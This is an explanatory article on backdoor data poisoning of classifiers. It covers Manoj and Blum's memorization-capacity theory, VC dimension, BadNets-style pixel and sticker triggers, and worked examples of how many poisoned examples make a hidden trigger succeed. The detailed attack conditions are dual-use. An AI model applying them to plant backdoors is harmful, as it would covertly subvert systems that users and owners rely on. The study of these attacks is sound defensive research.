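# When a classifier can learn a hidden backdoor trigger, and how model capacity decides it

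## Backdoors, classifiers and capacity

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label an e-mail as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand people. Machine learning produces a classifier by fitting it to training examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct label. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a classifier. The classifier labels ordinary inputs correctly, but it gives any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, a label that an attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually try to teach the classifier this rule along with the real task by adding their own examples to the training data. Whether the classifier learns the rule depends a good deal on its capacity, which is roughly how much it can represent, though other factors also matter.

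### A spam filter with a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use a spam filter to illustrate the attack. The attacker collects typical spam messages, adds a small mark to each, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, labels them "not spam", and gets them into the training set. The filter learns to associate the mark with that label. The attacker can then put the same mark on almost any spam message and the filter will let it through. The filter still sorts unmarked mail as well as before, so a user who watches only its everyday performance has no reason to suspect an attack.

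Each of those marked and mislabelled messages is a poisoned example. Their number is the poison count, and their share of the training set is the poison fraction. Fifty poisoned messages are 5 percent of a training set of a thousand but only 0.005 percent of a set of a million. The patch function stamps the mark onto a message, and Manoj and Blum require that it leave the true label unchanged. An invisible pixel meets this requirement because spam that contains one is still spam. Without the requirement the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could rewrite a spam message into a genuine lunch invitation and the filter would be right to pass it.

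Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. A backdoor needs both to be high. A filter that labeled every message "not spam" would have a perfect attack success rate, but it would miss all spam, so its owner would soon stop using it.

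### Where the idea came from

Tampering with training data is older than backdoors. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked spam filters by composing spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to reject legitimate mail too. These attacks degraded the classifier for everyone, which made them fairly easy to notice.

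Two groups introduced the quieter kind of attack in 2017, working at about the same time. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, after checking that this corner was dark in every ordinary image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an untampered network, and at most 0.09 percent of triggered images were not given the attacker's label. They then put a backdoor in a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3 percent of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. When the researchers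 stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They attacked face recognition, and one of their triggers was a pair of purple sunglasses. With 57 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000, fewer than one in ten thousand, the attack success rate passed 90 percent. They also wanted the backdoor to respond only to the chosen trigger, and not to a different pair of glasses, for example.

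Gu and colleagues point out that a backdoor would be easy to build from separate parts, with one network to read the digits, another to look for the trigger, and a final stage to choose between their outputs. But the attacker usually cannot add parts, because the user has already fixed the architecture, so a single network has to do all three jobs. The digit reader that Gu and colleagues trained managed this, and some of the filters in its first layer appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. Whether a given classifier can do the same depends on whether it has enough spare capacity.

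### Two things that resemble a poisoned backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, where the attacker takes the model as it is and searches for a weakness. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the trigger first, and training creates the weakness. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with glasses, but they needed a specially crafted pair for each wearer. With a backdoor, Chen and colleagues could use an ordinary pair from a shop, and anyone who knew the secret could wear them. However, the attacker must have access to both the training data and the later test inputs. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both.

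Eliminating adversarial examples would therefore not necessarily eliminate backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently.

Poisoning also differs from directly editing the weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Someone with access to the finished model could set the weights by hand, so they only need some setting that produces the backdoor to exist. A poisoner also needs ordinary training to reach such a setting from examples.

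In dirty-label poisoning, as in the spam example, the attacker replaces the true labels of the poisoned examples with the target label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels, so the model must learn the link between trigger and target label from correctly labelled examples. These look less suspicious, but an attacker typically needs more of them.

### Hypothesis classes and what they can fit

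Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, begin with a spam filter that memorises every message users have marked as spam. It classifies past messages correctly but is no help with new ones. To generalise, a learner must be restricted to rules of a particular form. The set of classifiers it can output is its hypothesis class. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, this class contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

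Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is the simplest way to choose from the class. It selects the classifier with the fewest errors on the training set, or with the lowest loss, a score for how far the predictions miss. ERM treats honest and poisoned examples alike, so an error on a marked message counts as much as an error on any other. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner uses ERM and that the true classifier belongs to the class, so a learner with clean data can expect to reach zero training error. Training a real network only approximates ERM, by adjusting the weights in small steps.

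To see how rich a given class is, suppose the filter uses just two numbers for each message, the count of links and the share of capital letters. Every message is then a point in a plane. A half-plane classifier draws a straight line and labels everything on one side as spam. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways, and some straight line produces each of them. With four points, at least one labelling is always impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

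A class's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for half-planes and *d* + 1 for linear classifiers with *d* features, so each added feature raises it by 1. The VC dimension is the standard measure of a class's capacity, according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), and a class with a low value is considered simple.

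Capacity matters because it governs how much data a learner needs. The usual framework is PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As Manoj (2025) explains in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, the name means that the output is *probably approximately correct*. A class is PAC learnable if, for any tolerable error ε and tolerable chance of failure δ, some finite number of random examples is enough for the learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the filter must sort at least 99 percent of new mail correctly in at least 95 percent of random draws of the training set.

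A central theorem ties these ideas together. In the form given by *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024), a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and in that case ERM learns it. When the class contains the true classifier, the number of examples that suffices is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

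where *d* now stands for the VC dimension. Doubling the VC dimension roughly doubles the bill. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, applies this bound to backdoors but concedes that it is loose for current large language models, whose VC dimension is enormous. It is better read as a guide to what depends on what than as a forecast for any particular network.

A backdoor exploits the fact that the PAC guarantee covers only data "from the same source." Ordinary mail never carries the attacker's mark, so marked messages lie outside the support, the region of input space where ordinary data occur. The guarantee does not constrain the classifier there, so a filter can satisfy it and still let every marked message through.

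The same mathematics also applies to the attacker's data. Poisoned messages are a random sample of marked spam, so a filter that fits enough of them will also tend to mislabel marked spam it has never seen. VC dimension alone doesn't determine whether this will happen, because the ordinary task may use up all the flexibility of the class. The outcome depends on how much flexibility is left over, which Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity.

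### Three senses of "cannot be learned"

A backdoor trigger can fail because no classifier in the hypothesis class both performs the ordinary task and obeys the trigger. In their conference slides, Manoj and Blum give a small example where such a classifier does exist. Inputs are strings of three bits, ordinary inputs always end in 0, and the hypothesis class consists of decision lists, which are chains of if-then tests. The attacker's trigger is a final 1. The rule "If the last bit is 1, output the target label; otherwise do what the true classifier does" is itself a decision list, so the class already contains the backdoored classifier. The class of half-planes contains no backdoored classifier when ordinary inputs fill the entire plane. Only the true line classifies all of those inputs correctly, and it already determines the label of every point where an input with the trigger could fall.

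Manoj and Blum prove that without such spare capacity the attacker cannot succeed, no matter how many poisoned examples they add. They count an attack as successful only if some classifier in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error, and the one that ERM selects mislabels nearly all new triggered inputs. The proof does not cover an attacker who would accept a less reliable backdoor and some loss of clean accuracy.

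A backdoor can also fail when the class contains a suitable classifier but the poison is too scarce or too weak for training to select it. If the attacker plants a single marked message, a rich filter can fit that message using another feature, such as the sender's name, and the mark then has no effect on other spam. If the attacker plants more marked messages from many senders, the mark becomes the one thing they have in common. Early experiments showed that the attack's success is a matter of degree. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the error on triggered images fell as the poison fraction rose, though clean accuracy also fell somewhat. Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon or a patch of random noise into photographs and found that the attack success rate rose with the strength of the blend.

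The remaining obstacle is computational. Even if the class contains a suitable classifier and the attacker can supply unlimited poisoned data, there may be no efficient training procedure that finds the classifier, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. Kaneko gives a short argument for why this limits poisoning. The trigger rule is the yes-or-no function that decides whether an input counts as triggered. Training a model on the poisoned data and then checking which inputs set off the backdoor is a way of learning this rule from labelled examples. So if no efficient procedure can learn a certain rule from examples, poisoning cannot install it either.

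Cryptography offers candidates for trigger rules that are hard to learn, built around a secret key, though their hardness rests on unproven assumptions. A larger network can make up for too little capacity, and a more persistent attacker can make up for too few poisoned examples, but neither makes a hard rule easier to learn. Kaneko's argument assumes that information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

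## Memorization capacity: the exact condition for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum measure leftover flexibility with a number called memorization capacity. It depends on the hypothesis class, the true classifier, the ordinary data and the patch functions available to the attacker. If it is at least 1, there is a backdoor that ERM will learn from enough poisoned examples. If it is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success, except with some unusual hypothesis classes that their proof does not account for.

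### What the attacker must achieve

There are two labels, +1 and −1. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution $D$, and a true classifier $h^*$ in the hypothesis class $H$ labels each input correctly. Each label covers at least 2 percent of ordinary inputs. The attacker knows $D$ and $h^*$ exactly, while the learner sees only random labelled examples. Both know the family of patch functions the attacker must choose from, but a learner that simply applies ERM doesn't use this knowledge.

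A patch function is consistent with the true classifier if $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$. The theorems require this only for ordinary inputs. For example, suppose that $h^*$ has a straight boundary and that every ordinary input lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from it. A shift shorter than γ can't carry any ordinary input across the boundary, so it meets this requirement, even though it could change the true label of an unusual input right next to the boundary. A shift of any length parallel to the boundary changes no labels.

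The attacker chooses a target label *t*, a patch function and a poison count *m*. They draw *m* random ordinary inputs whose true label is not *t*, patch them, and label them *t*. They can't place hand-crafted points wherever these would do most damage. In what Manoj and Blum call Problem 2, the attack succeeds if two things hold:

- Some classifier in $H$ fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error.
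- With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that ERM returns gives the label *t* to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new patched inputs whose true label is not *t*. This must hold for every possible size of the clean sample.

A learner who expects zero training error gets it, so the perfect fit keeps the attack hidden. The sample-size requirement is strict because the attacker must choose *m* without knowing whether the learner will collect a thousand clean examples or a billion. This requirement also makes clean accuracy relevant, although it isn't one of the stated conditions. With enough clean data, ERM returns a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs, so a successful attack must work even when clean accuracy is high.

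### The definition

Take any family $C$ of sets of inputs. The class $H$ can memorise *k* sets from $C$ on top of $h^*$ if $C$ contains *k* nonempty sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$, no two of which overlap, with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, each +1 or −1, there is a classifier $\hat h$ in $H$ such that

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \text{ and every } i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

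The memorization capacity, written $\text{mcap}(h^*, H, C)$, is the largest such *k*.

Memorization capacity is the maximum number of extra sets that the class can label in every possible combination while still doing the ordinary task perfectly. These sets must have zero probability under $D$. If $X_1$ had positive probability, at least one choice of $b_1$ would force the classifier to contradict $h^*$ on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum's slides include this condition in the definition, although it follows from the rest. A memorized set can contain infinitely many inputs, but they all receive the same label, so the class stores only one bit per set.

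An attacker can only use sets that a patch function can produce. Each allowed patch function sends the ordinary inputs that do not have label *t* to some patched set,

$$X = \text{patch}\big(\{x \text{ in the support of } D : h^*(x) \neq t\}\big),$$

and the relevant family $C$ consists of these patched sets. A capacity of at least 1 then means that, for some patch function, the class can give the whole patched set either label without disturbing ordinary inputs. One of the two labellings costs nothing, because $h^*$ already gives patched inputs their true label. Spare capacity is needed only for the attacker's label.

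### An example on a line

Suppose every clean input is a point $x = (z, 0)$ in the plane, where $|z|$ is between 1 and 2, and the input's label is the sign of $z$. The hypothesis class is the half-planes. The trigger sets the second coordinate, $x_2$, to 4 and leaves $z$ unchanged, so it does not affect the true label. The attacker wants triggered negative points to receive the label +1.

The patched set is the segment of points (*z*, 4) with *z* between −2 and −1. The true classifier, sign(*z*), labels this segment −1. The classifier sign(*z* + *x*₂) agrees with the true classifier on clean data, where *x*₂ is 0. But it labels triggered negative points +1, because *z* + 4 is between 2 and 3. Half-planes can therefore give the segment either label, so the capacity is at least 1.

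The attacker tilts the classifier's boundary from the true one, a vertical line through the origin, to a diagonal through the same point. All clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis, which both lines cross at the origin, so they classify every clean input the same way, however much clean data there is.

### Why a capacity of 1 is enough

Theorem 9 in the paper states that if the capacity on the patched sets is at least 1, some patch function gives a successful attack. Manoj and Blum prove it using the more general result for *k* triggers.

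By definition, $H$ contains a classifier $\hat h$ that assigns the label $t$ to every input in the patched set and agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs. So $\hat h$ perfectly fits any sample of clean and poisoned examples.

ERM might return another classifier that also fits perfectly. In the line example, suppose the only poisoned example is the point (−1.5, 4), labelled +1. The classifier sign(z + 0.4x₂) fits it, since −1.5 + 1.6 is positive, but still labels triggered points with *z* below −1.6 as −1. If *z* is spread evenly, these are 40 percent of triggered negative points. More poisoned examples rule out such classifiers, because learning the backdoor is itself a PAC problem in which the correct label is always *t*. If the VC dimension is finite and *m* is large enough, then with high probability every classifier in $H$ that fits the sample gives the label *t* to nearly all new patched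 inputs.

The attack works for any clean sample size because every classifier that fits the poisoned examples has the backdoor. Adding clean examples only narrows the choice among these classifiers. The required *m* depends on the VC dimension and the desired reliability, not on the amount of clean data.

### Why a capacity of 0 should rule a backdoor out

Theorem 10 is the converse. Suppose the capacity is 0 but an attack succeeds, and let *p* be the probability that an ordinary input falls in the patched set.

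If *p* is positive, the attack conflicts with the clean data. Suppose *p* is 0.2. The true label of the patched inputs is not *t*, so a classifier that assigns *t* to at least five sixths of them is wrong on at least one sixth of all ordinary inputs. But a large enough clean sample forces the error of ERM below one sixth, so ERM cannot return such a classifier.

So *p* must be 0. The backdoored classifier labels the patched set *t*, while $h^*$ gives it the opposite label. Manoj and Blum conclude that the class can label the set both ways, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the starting assumption.

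This last step has a gap, because a successful attack produces a classifier that agrees with $h^*$ on nearly all ordinary inputs, while the definition of capacity requires agreement with probability 1. An attack can therefore succeed even when the capacity is 0. For example, let ordinary inputs be random numbers between 0 and 1, with true label +1 above one half and −1 below, and let the trigger be an extra bit that is normally off. Besides the true classifier, $H$ contains a classifier $h_n$ for each integer $n \geq 3$, which labels every triggered input +1 and also mislabels ordinary inputs below $1/n$ as +1. Since every $h_n$ makes some errors on ordinary data, the capacity is 0. But any finite clean sample has a smallest input, and every $h_n$ with $1/n$ below that input fits the sample perfectly. A single poisoned example then forces ERM to pick one of these classifiers, and the attack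 meets both conditions of Problem 2.

The step is sound for a finite class, apart from exceptions of probability zero, because enough clean data will rule out every classifier that disagrees with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs. Any network on a real computer stores its weights with finite precision, so its class is finite. The gap is therefore mostly technical, although the clean data required might be far more than anyone could collect.

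### Several triggers at once

If the capacity is at least *k*, the attacker can install *k* triggers in the same classifier, each with its own target label. The proof is nearly the same as for one trigger. Some classifier in $H$ gives each of the *k* patched sets its target label, and the attacker supplies a separate batch of poisoned examples for each trigger. The required size of each batch grows only logarithmically with *k*.

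The line example has enough capacity for two backdoors. A second trigger sets $x_2$ to −4, and the attacker uses it to make the classifier label positive points as negative. The half-planes in the table all classify the clean data correctly, and together they produce all four combinations of labels on the two patched sets.

| Negative points with x₂ = 4 | Positive points with x₂ = −4 | Half-plane |
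|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | sign(z) |
| +1 | −1 | sign(z + x₂) |
| +1 | +1 | sign(8z + 3x₂ + 6) |
| −1 | −1 | sign(8z + 3x₂ − 6) |

The capacity is therefore at least 2. But the attacker only needs sign(z + x₂), which flips both groups. If the class allowed only lines through the origin, no line in it could give both patched sets the same label. The capacity on these sets would fall to 1, but both triggers would still work with sign(z + x₂). So a capacity of *k* is sufficient for *k* triggers but not always necessary. Manoj and Blum slightly overstate this in their slides when they write that capacity "dictates the number of backdoor attacks simultaneously possible".

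### Why VC dimension is the wrong measure

Memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension. If a class can memorize *k* sets, it can label *k* points, one from each set, in all $2^k$ ways, so its VC dimension is at least *k*.

Memorization capacity can be as large as the VC dimension. Manoj and Blum give an example in which all the ordinary data sit at the origin, and the class consists of linear classifiers in *d* dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. Fitting the ordinary data uses none of the VC dimension, so all *d* units are available for memorizing. For half-planes with clean data that fill the plane, the capacity is 0. In the line example it is at least 2, although the VC dimension is the same.

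The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, but whether the class can learn a backdoor also depends on where the data lie, what the true classifier is and what the patch functions can do. A low VC dimension limits the number of sets the class can memorise, but a high one doesn't show that it can memorise any.

Memorization capacity measures how much a class can store while still doing the real task perfectly. It is also different from the ability to memorise training data, which researchers often test by giving ordinary training images random labels and checking whether a network can still fit them. A network that fits random labels no longer does the real task. Manoj and Blum mention work of this kind by Arpit and colleagues, as well as work by Feldman and Zhang on the theory that networks must memorise rare training examples to generalise.

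A class can learn a backdoor without being able to fit random labels, and the reverse is also possible. Half-planes can't fit random labels on four points, but in the line example they can learn a backdoor that covers infinitely many points. For the reverse case, take a finite set of inputs and the class of all possible labellings of it. This class can fit any random labels, but if all of those inputs occur in ordinary data, its memorization capacity is 0. Random labels also have no pattern that could carry over to new inputs, whereas a backdoor has to carry over to be useful to the attacker.

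### How much depends on the assumptions

Real data rarely have noise-free labels, as assumed here. Suppose 1 percent of the clean labels in the line example are wrong. No half-plane will fit a large sample perfectly, so every attack is a failure under Problem 2. But the attack still works, because sign(z) and sign(z + x₂) make exactly the same errors on the clean examples, and sign(z) also gets every poisoned example wrong. ERM therefore selects the backdoored classifier over sign(z). The noise may even help the attacker, since a learner who expects some training error will not be alarmed by a little more. The same problem arises if the true classifier lies outside the class.

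Requiring exact agreement and success at every sample size can also make a vulnerable problem look safe. Suppose one ordinary input in a thousand naturally has $x_2 = 4$, and half of these are negative. The patched set then has positive probability, so the class can't memorise it, and if this is the only available trigger, the capacity is 0. Suppose the learner then gets 10,000 clean examples, about five of them negative points that happen to carry the trigger, plus 100 poisoned examples. The classifier sign(z + x₂) makes about five errors, and sign(z) makes 100. ERM will therefore pick a classifier that makes at most about five errors, so at least 95 of the poisoned examples get the attacker's label. The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most about 0.05 percent. It fails only when the clean sample grows past about 200,000, where the clean negative examples with the trigger begin to outnumber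 the poisoned ones. An attacker who knows roughly how large the dataset is can add more poisoned examples. In their slides, Manoj and Blum list the finite-data setting as an open question.

So a capacity of 0 is weak evidence of safety in practice. A small departure from the assumptions can let a backdoor in.

The attacker does not always need perfect knowledge of the data. Manoj and Blum show that for linear classifiers with many unused features, a shift in a random direction usually works as a trigger, because most of it falls outside the dimensions the data occupy. If the data occupy *s* dimensions out of *d* and have margin γ, their original proof requires *d* to be at least of order $s \log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$. Manoj's 2025 thesis lowers this to $(s + \log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$ but otherwise leaves the definition and the main theorems unchanged. For *s* = 100 and δ = 0.01, the new bound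 requires about a ninth as many dimensions, ignoring constants.

ERM is a more serious idealisation. It assumes unlimited computing time and does not favour any of the classifiers that fit equally well. Kaneko points out that no efficient procedure can even approximate ERM over a class that contains one of the hard-to-learn trigger rules. A positive capacity therefore does not guarantee a backdoor in practice.

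Real learners also tend to prefer some classifiers, such as those with small weights. In the line example, a trigger that sets $x_2$ to only 0.01 works as well as any other under plain ERM, because sign(z + 300x₂) flips every triggered negative point. A learner that penalises large weights would tend to avoid this classifier. Manoj and Blum prove a result of this kind, in which limiting the weights makes a short trigger impossible to fit with the required margin, so the poison can be detected from the training error. The result does not apply to the line example, because the margin there is 1 and the example's own trigger moves each input by 4.

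A penalty on large weights does not remove the line backdoor either. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, study a learner that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\, f \cdot x_i),$$

where *f* is the vector of weights, $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and *C* sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty. They prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. If it lies in a direction that clean data never use, the poisoned linear model is identical to the clean one on ordinary inputs.

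For instance, suppose the attacker in the line example adds one poisoned point at (0, 4) with the label +1. The clean examples affect only the weight on *z*, and the poisoned one affects only the weight on $x_2$, so the learner sets the two weights independently. The weight on *z* is at most 1, as it would be without the poison. The weight on $x_2$ becomes 1/4 if *C* is at least 1/16. At test time the attacker sets $x_2$ to anything above 8, which adds more than 2 to the score and flips every negative point. This attacker has more freedom than the one in Problem 2, because the poisoned point need not be a patched ordinary input and the trigger can be stronger at test time than in training.

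Regularisation can still change which triggers work best. According to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), attack success on regularised linear models peaks at a finite trigger strength, then declines. Memorization capacity can't account for this because it depends only on which classifiers exist.

### Large networks

A large neural network almost always meets the condition. For example, a network that performs the ordinary task perfectly can be given the single-pixel backdoor of Gu and colleagues by adding a unit that outputs zero when that pixel is dark, as it is in every ordinary image, and a positive value when it is bright. A large weight connects this unit to the target label's score. The unit therefore leaves the network's outputs on ordinary images unchanged and, on triggered images, raises the target label's score above all the others. In a deeper network, one spare unit in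 each layer is enough to pass the signal along.

A network with even this much spare room therefore has a memorization capacity of at least 1 for any trigger that a single unit can detect and that ordinary data never contain. More spare units allow more triggers. The upper limit from VC dimension rules out very little here because, as Kaneko notes, a network's VC dimension grows as a power of its number of parameters.

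The capacity condition is useful for determining whether a backdoor can exist, but nearly useless for comparing one large network with another. It does not depend on how conspicuous the trigger is, and it does not specify how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. The proof of Theorem 9 gives a sufficient number, but it relies on VC dimension, and Manoj and Blum caution that such arguments do not explain how neural networks generalise.

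Later theory therefore studies how well a backdoor works and what the attack requires. Ding and coauthors derive upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's performance, on both clean and triggered inputs, for any attack that uses a constant trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger must be when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. If that fraction falls to a sixteenth of its original value, the trigger must be four times as strong under lazy training, where the network's internal features stay almost fixed, but only twice as strong under feature learning, where they adapt to the data. A backdoor can exist in both cases, so capacity alone would not show this difference.

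## Gaps in the data and the shape of decision regions

In the line example, the classifier could learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary data because those data did not vary in the second coordinate. Manoj and Blum calculate memorization capacity for three families of problems that differ in how much of the input space contains no data and how flexible the classifier's decision boundary is.

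### Data in a subspace

Suppose that inputs have *d* coordinates but all ordinary data lie in a subspace of only *s* dimensions, as when *d* − *s* pixels are dark in every image. If the hypothesis class consists of linear classifiers and the attacker may shift inputs by any fixed vector, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. For example, if 60 of an image's 784 pixels are always dark, a linear classifier can learn at least 60 triggers at once.

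Manoj and Blum prove this by writing down the backdoored classifier. Scale the true weight vector $w^*$ so that the score $w^* \cdot x$ is at least 1 in size on all ordinary data. If these inputs have length at most *R* and margin γ, their scores are at most *R*/γ in size. Now take *k* = *d* − *s* unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ at right angles to the data and to each other. Trigger *i* shifts an input by $\eta_i v_i$, and the attacker wants it to produce the label $t_i$. The classifier is

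$$\hat h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(w^* \cdot x + \frac{2R}{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{t_i}{\eta_i}\, v_i \cdot x\Big).$$

On an ordinary input, every $v_i \cdot x$ is zero, so the sum is too and the label is correct. On an input with trigger *j*, the sum adds exactly $t_j \cdot 2R/\gamma$ to the original score. The original score is at most half that size, so it can't cancel the addition, and the label is $t_j$.

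Each unused dimension therefore provides room for at least one trigger, however short the shift.

The argument works only if there are directions in which ordinary data do not vary at all. Most real data vary at least slightly in every direction, so the opposite extreme is worth examining.

### Data that fill a convex body

Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is 0 when the ordinary inputs fill a convex body, such as a ball or a box, and the hypothesis class consists of half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. They assume that a subset of the body has zero probability exactly when it has zero volume. The result covers sets of every shape, including those that no patch function could produce.

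The reason is the same as for half-planes when the data fill the whole plane. The true boundary cuts through the interior of the body, so any other half-space mislabels a region of positive volume.

Manoj and Blum give a longer argument that also explains why convexity matters. If a half-space correctly labels almost all of the positive part of the body, it must also correctly label every point between the ones it already labels correctly. Those points include the whole interior, so there are no holes in which to hide a trigger.

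For a half-space, data filling a small ball around part of the boundary determine the entire boundary, including the parts far from any ordinary input. This works only because the boundary is flat, so any piece of it determines the rest. A neural network that classifies everything in the ball correctly can still do almost anything outside it.

### Extra sign changes on an interval

A more flexible class can have positive capacity even when the data leave no gap. Let ordinary inputs be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class contains all functions that switch between −1 and +1 at most *d* times along the interval, and the true classifier switches *s* times. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down.

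Suppose the true label changes once, from −1 to +1 at 0.5, and the class allows five switches. A classifier can label the single point 0.2 as +1 by switching up and immediately back down, which uses two extra switches. It can also do this at 0.3, which brings the total to five, so the capacity is at least 2.

In the subspace example, the memorised sets had zero probability because they contained no ordinary data. Here the data can fall anywhere, so the proof in the appendix makes each memorised set a single point, which has zero probability under a continuous distribution. A classifier can therefore misclassify the point 0.2, for example, and still be correct with probability 1.

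This kind of capacity is of little use to an attacker. If the memorised set is the point 0.2, the trigger has to turn every negative input into the number 0.2. In the spam example, the trigger would have to replace every spam message with the same fixed text. More generally, a function with finitely many switches can mislabel only finitely many points without increasing its expected error, so the trigger would have to erase nearly all the differences between inputs.

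A more realistic trigger might compress all the negative inputs into the interval from 0.20 to 0.21 while preserving their order. This interval has positive probability, so no classifier in the class can memorise it in the strict sense. But flipping the label there takes only two extra switches and lowers clean accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

The strict capacity can also change for reasons that make no practical difference. On a computer, inputs take finitely many values. If there are a million equally likely values, each has positive probability, so the capacity is 0. A classifier can still mislabel just one of them, and it would be wrong on only one ordinary input in a million.

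### Small errors and distant triggers

The result for convex bodies is fragile in the same way. Suppose ordinary inputs (*z*, *x*₂) fill a rectangle evenly, with *z* between −2 and 2 and *x*₂ between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign of *z*. Both coordinates vary, so there is no unused dimension, and the capacity is 0 for lines through the origin.

The classifiers sign(*z* + *c*·*x*₂) tilt the boundary away from the vertical. Each one mislabels two triangles between the vertical line and the tilted line. Each triangle has height 1 and base *c*, so their total area is *c*. The rectangle has area 8, so the clean error is *c*/8 for *c* up to 2.

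Suppose a trigger sets *x*₂ to τ, and the attacker wants negative inputs to be labeled +1. Inputs with *z* = −2 are the hardest to flip, and flipping them requires *c*·τ > 2. The clean error is then just over 1/(4τ).

| Trigger sets x₂ to | Tilt c must exceed | Clean error is just over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.25% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.25% |

The backdoor ruins the classifier if the trigger has to stay within the range of ordinary data. When the trigger can set *x*₂ to 20, the backdoor results in an error rate of only 1.25 percent, which many users would attribute to ordinary imperfection, because a small tilt barely moves the boundary near the data but moves it a long way farther out.

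ERM would choose the tilted classifier once doing so reduces total errors. In a large sample, this happens when the ratio of poisoned to clean examples exceeds 1/(4τ). That threshold is one poisoned example for every 80 clean ones when τ = 20, and one for every four when τ = 1.

A margin between the classes removes even this small clean error. If no data lies in the strip where *z* is between −1 and 1, the classifier sign(*z* + *c*·*x*₂) makes no clean errors for any *c* below 1, and a trigger that sets *x*₂ to 20 needs *c* just over 0.1. The capacity is therefore at least 1, although both coordinates still vary. A trigger that sets *x*₂ to 1 still needs *c* above 2, which gives a clean error of about 12.5 percent.

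A capacity of exactly 0 offers little protection once triggers can leave the support and the user tolerates small errors. Pixel values have a maximum, so an attacker can't turn one pixel up to 20. But the relevant measure is how far the trigger moves an input compared with how much ordinary data vary in the same direction, and images vary very little in some directions.

### The sparse band between classes

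Real classes rarely have a completely empty strip between them, but few ordinary inputs may lie there. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, analyse what a handful of mislabelled examples in this sparse region can do. They work with features, the numbers that a network computes from an input before its final layer turns them into a score for each class. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average feature vectors of two classes. The boundary band consists of the feature vectors *u* for which

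$$\Big| \Big(u - \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}\Big) \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2) \Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Equivalently, the squared distances from *u* to the two averages differ by at most 2ε, so the band contains the points that are about equally close to both classes.

In their Proposition 1, an attacker takes *k* training examples from the band and gives them all the target label. After training, the probability that a point in the band receives the target label approaches 1 exponentially fast as *k* grows. Clean accuracy falls only in proportion to *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. As in the rectangle, the boundary can move across a thin region without changing the labels of many ordinary inputs.

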